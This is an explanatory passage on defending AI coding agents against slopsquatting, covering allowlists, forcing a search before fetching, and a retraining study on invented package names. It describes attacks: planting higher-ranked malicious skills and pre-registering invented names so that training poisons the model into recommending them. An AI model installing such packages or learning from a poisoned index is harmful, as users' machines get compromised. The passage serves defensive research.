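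Allowlists are stricter but take more work, especially with agents. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on a developer's. If a person spent two minutes approving each package, the developer's approvals would take nearly 12 hours a month. Approving each package only once would reduce this a lot, because projects reuse many packages, but people would still be tempted to approve everything without looking.

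### Searching before fetching

In experiments, Spira and colleagues found that an agent that looks up a repository before cloning it rarely gets the owner wrong. They therefore propose requiring the search. A developer could show the model examples of plans that begin with a search, or have the software check for words such as "clone" and "install". Their most reliable suggestion is to change the fetching tool so that it won't run until a search has been done, because then the model can't skip the search.

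A rule in the fetching tool would not protect a user who asks only for a command, because the assistant fetches nothing and the user then pastes the command into a terminal. Even the April 2026 version of Cursor CLI, which usually searched when told to clone the AirPods project, gave a wrong address in 60 percent of runs when asked to "write" the command. To prevent such errors, the assistant would also have to check any address it writes.

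Requiring agents to search also gives attackers a reason to manipulate search results. An attacker who can't register the name an agent is looking for may still be able to publish a skill that ranks above the real one. Searching is a good defence against a model's faulty memory, but the agent still needs a way to confirm that the result is genuine, such as a link from the project's own website.

### Training models not to invent names

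A model that never invented a package name would give slopsquatters nothing to register. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to reduce invented names by retraining two small DeepSeek coding models. In their method, called adaptive unlearning, the model answers programming questions and lists the packages its code needs. A program looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's index. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely.

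Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss has three parts:

loss = 1.00 × L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(rest)

L(real) is high when the model gives a low probability to real package names that it has produced. L(invented) is high when the model gives a high probability to names that don't exist. L(rest) covers all the other text and keeps the model close to its normal behaviour. In a first attempt without L(rest), the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

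The model trains several times on the same answers before it produces new ones. When a question no longer leads to invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. The rewording seems to help a lot. In one comparison, models trained with it invented 3.9 percent of names on the test questions, while models trained only on the original questions invented 12.7 percent.

The table compares the full method with gradient ascent, a simpler technique that directly lowers the probability of the invented names. The coding score is the average share of problems solved on four standard tests.

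| Model | Training | Names that were invented | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning reduced invented names the most in both models, but the larger model lost about four points on the coding tests. A company that cared most about coding might prefer gradient ascent for that model, since it halved the error rate with almost no loss in coding performance.

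The test was also narrow. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 questions, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same questions. The improvement held when the questions were reworded, but it was not tested on new subjects. The models were small, and the researchers could not afford to retrain one of the largest. Leading models already invent only about 4 to 5 percent of package names on Churilov's broader set of questions, so the gain for them could be smaller.

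A simpler defence is to look up every name before showing the answer to the user. Spracklen and colleagues argue that this check slows each response and requires access to the registry, while retraining also protects people who run the model without a checker. The two methods can work together, but they share the weakness of treating any name that exists as safe.

An attacker can exploit this by registering an invented name before training begins. The program then finds the name on PyPI and labels it as real, so training makes the model recommend the malicious package more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the process would reveal the error. They recommend using a copy of the index vetted for such registrations.

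Accidental poisoning should be uncommon, since people registered only about 1 percent of Churilov's invented names within six months. A deliberate attacker would concentrate on names that many models produce. One precaution would be to check names against a package index from before the model's release, which can't contain names that attackers learned by questioning that model. The index could still contain names they learned from earlier models, and the check would wrongly mark newer packages as invented.
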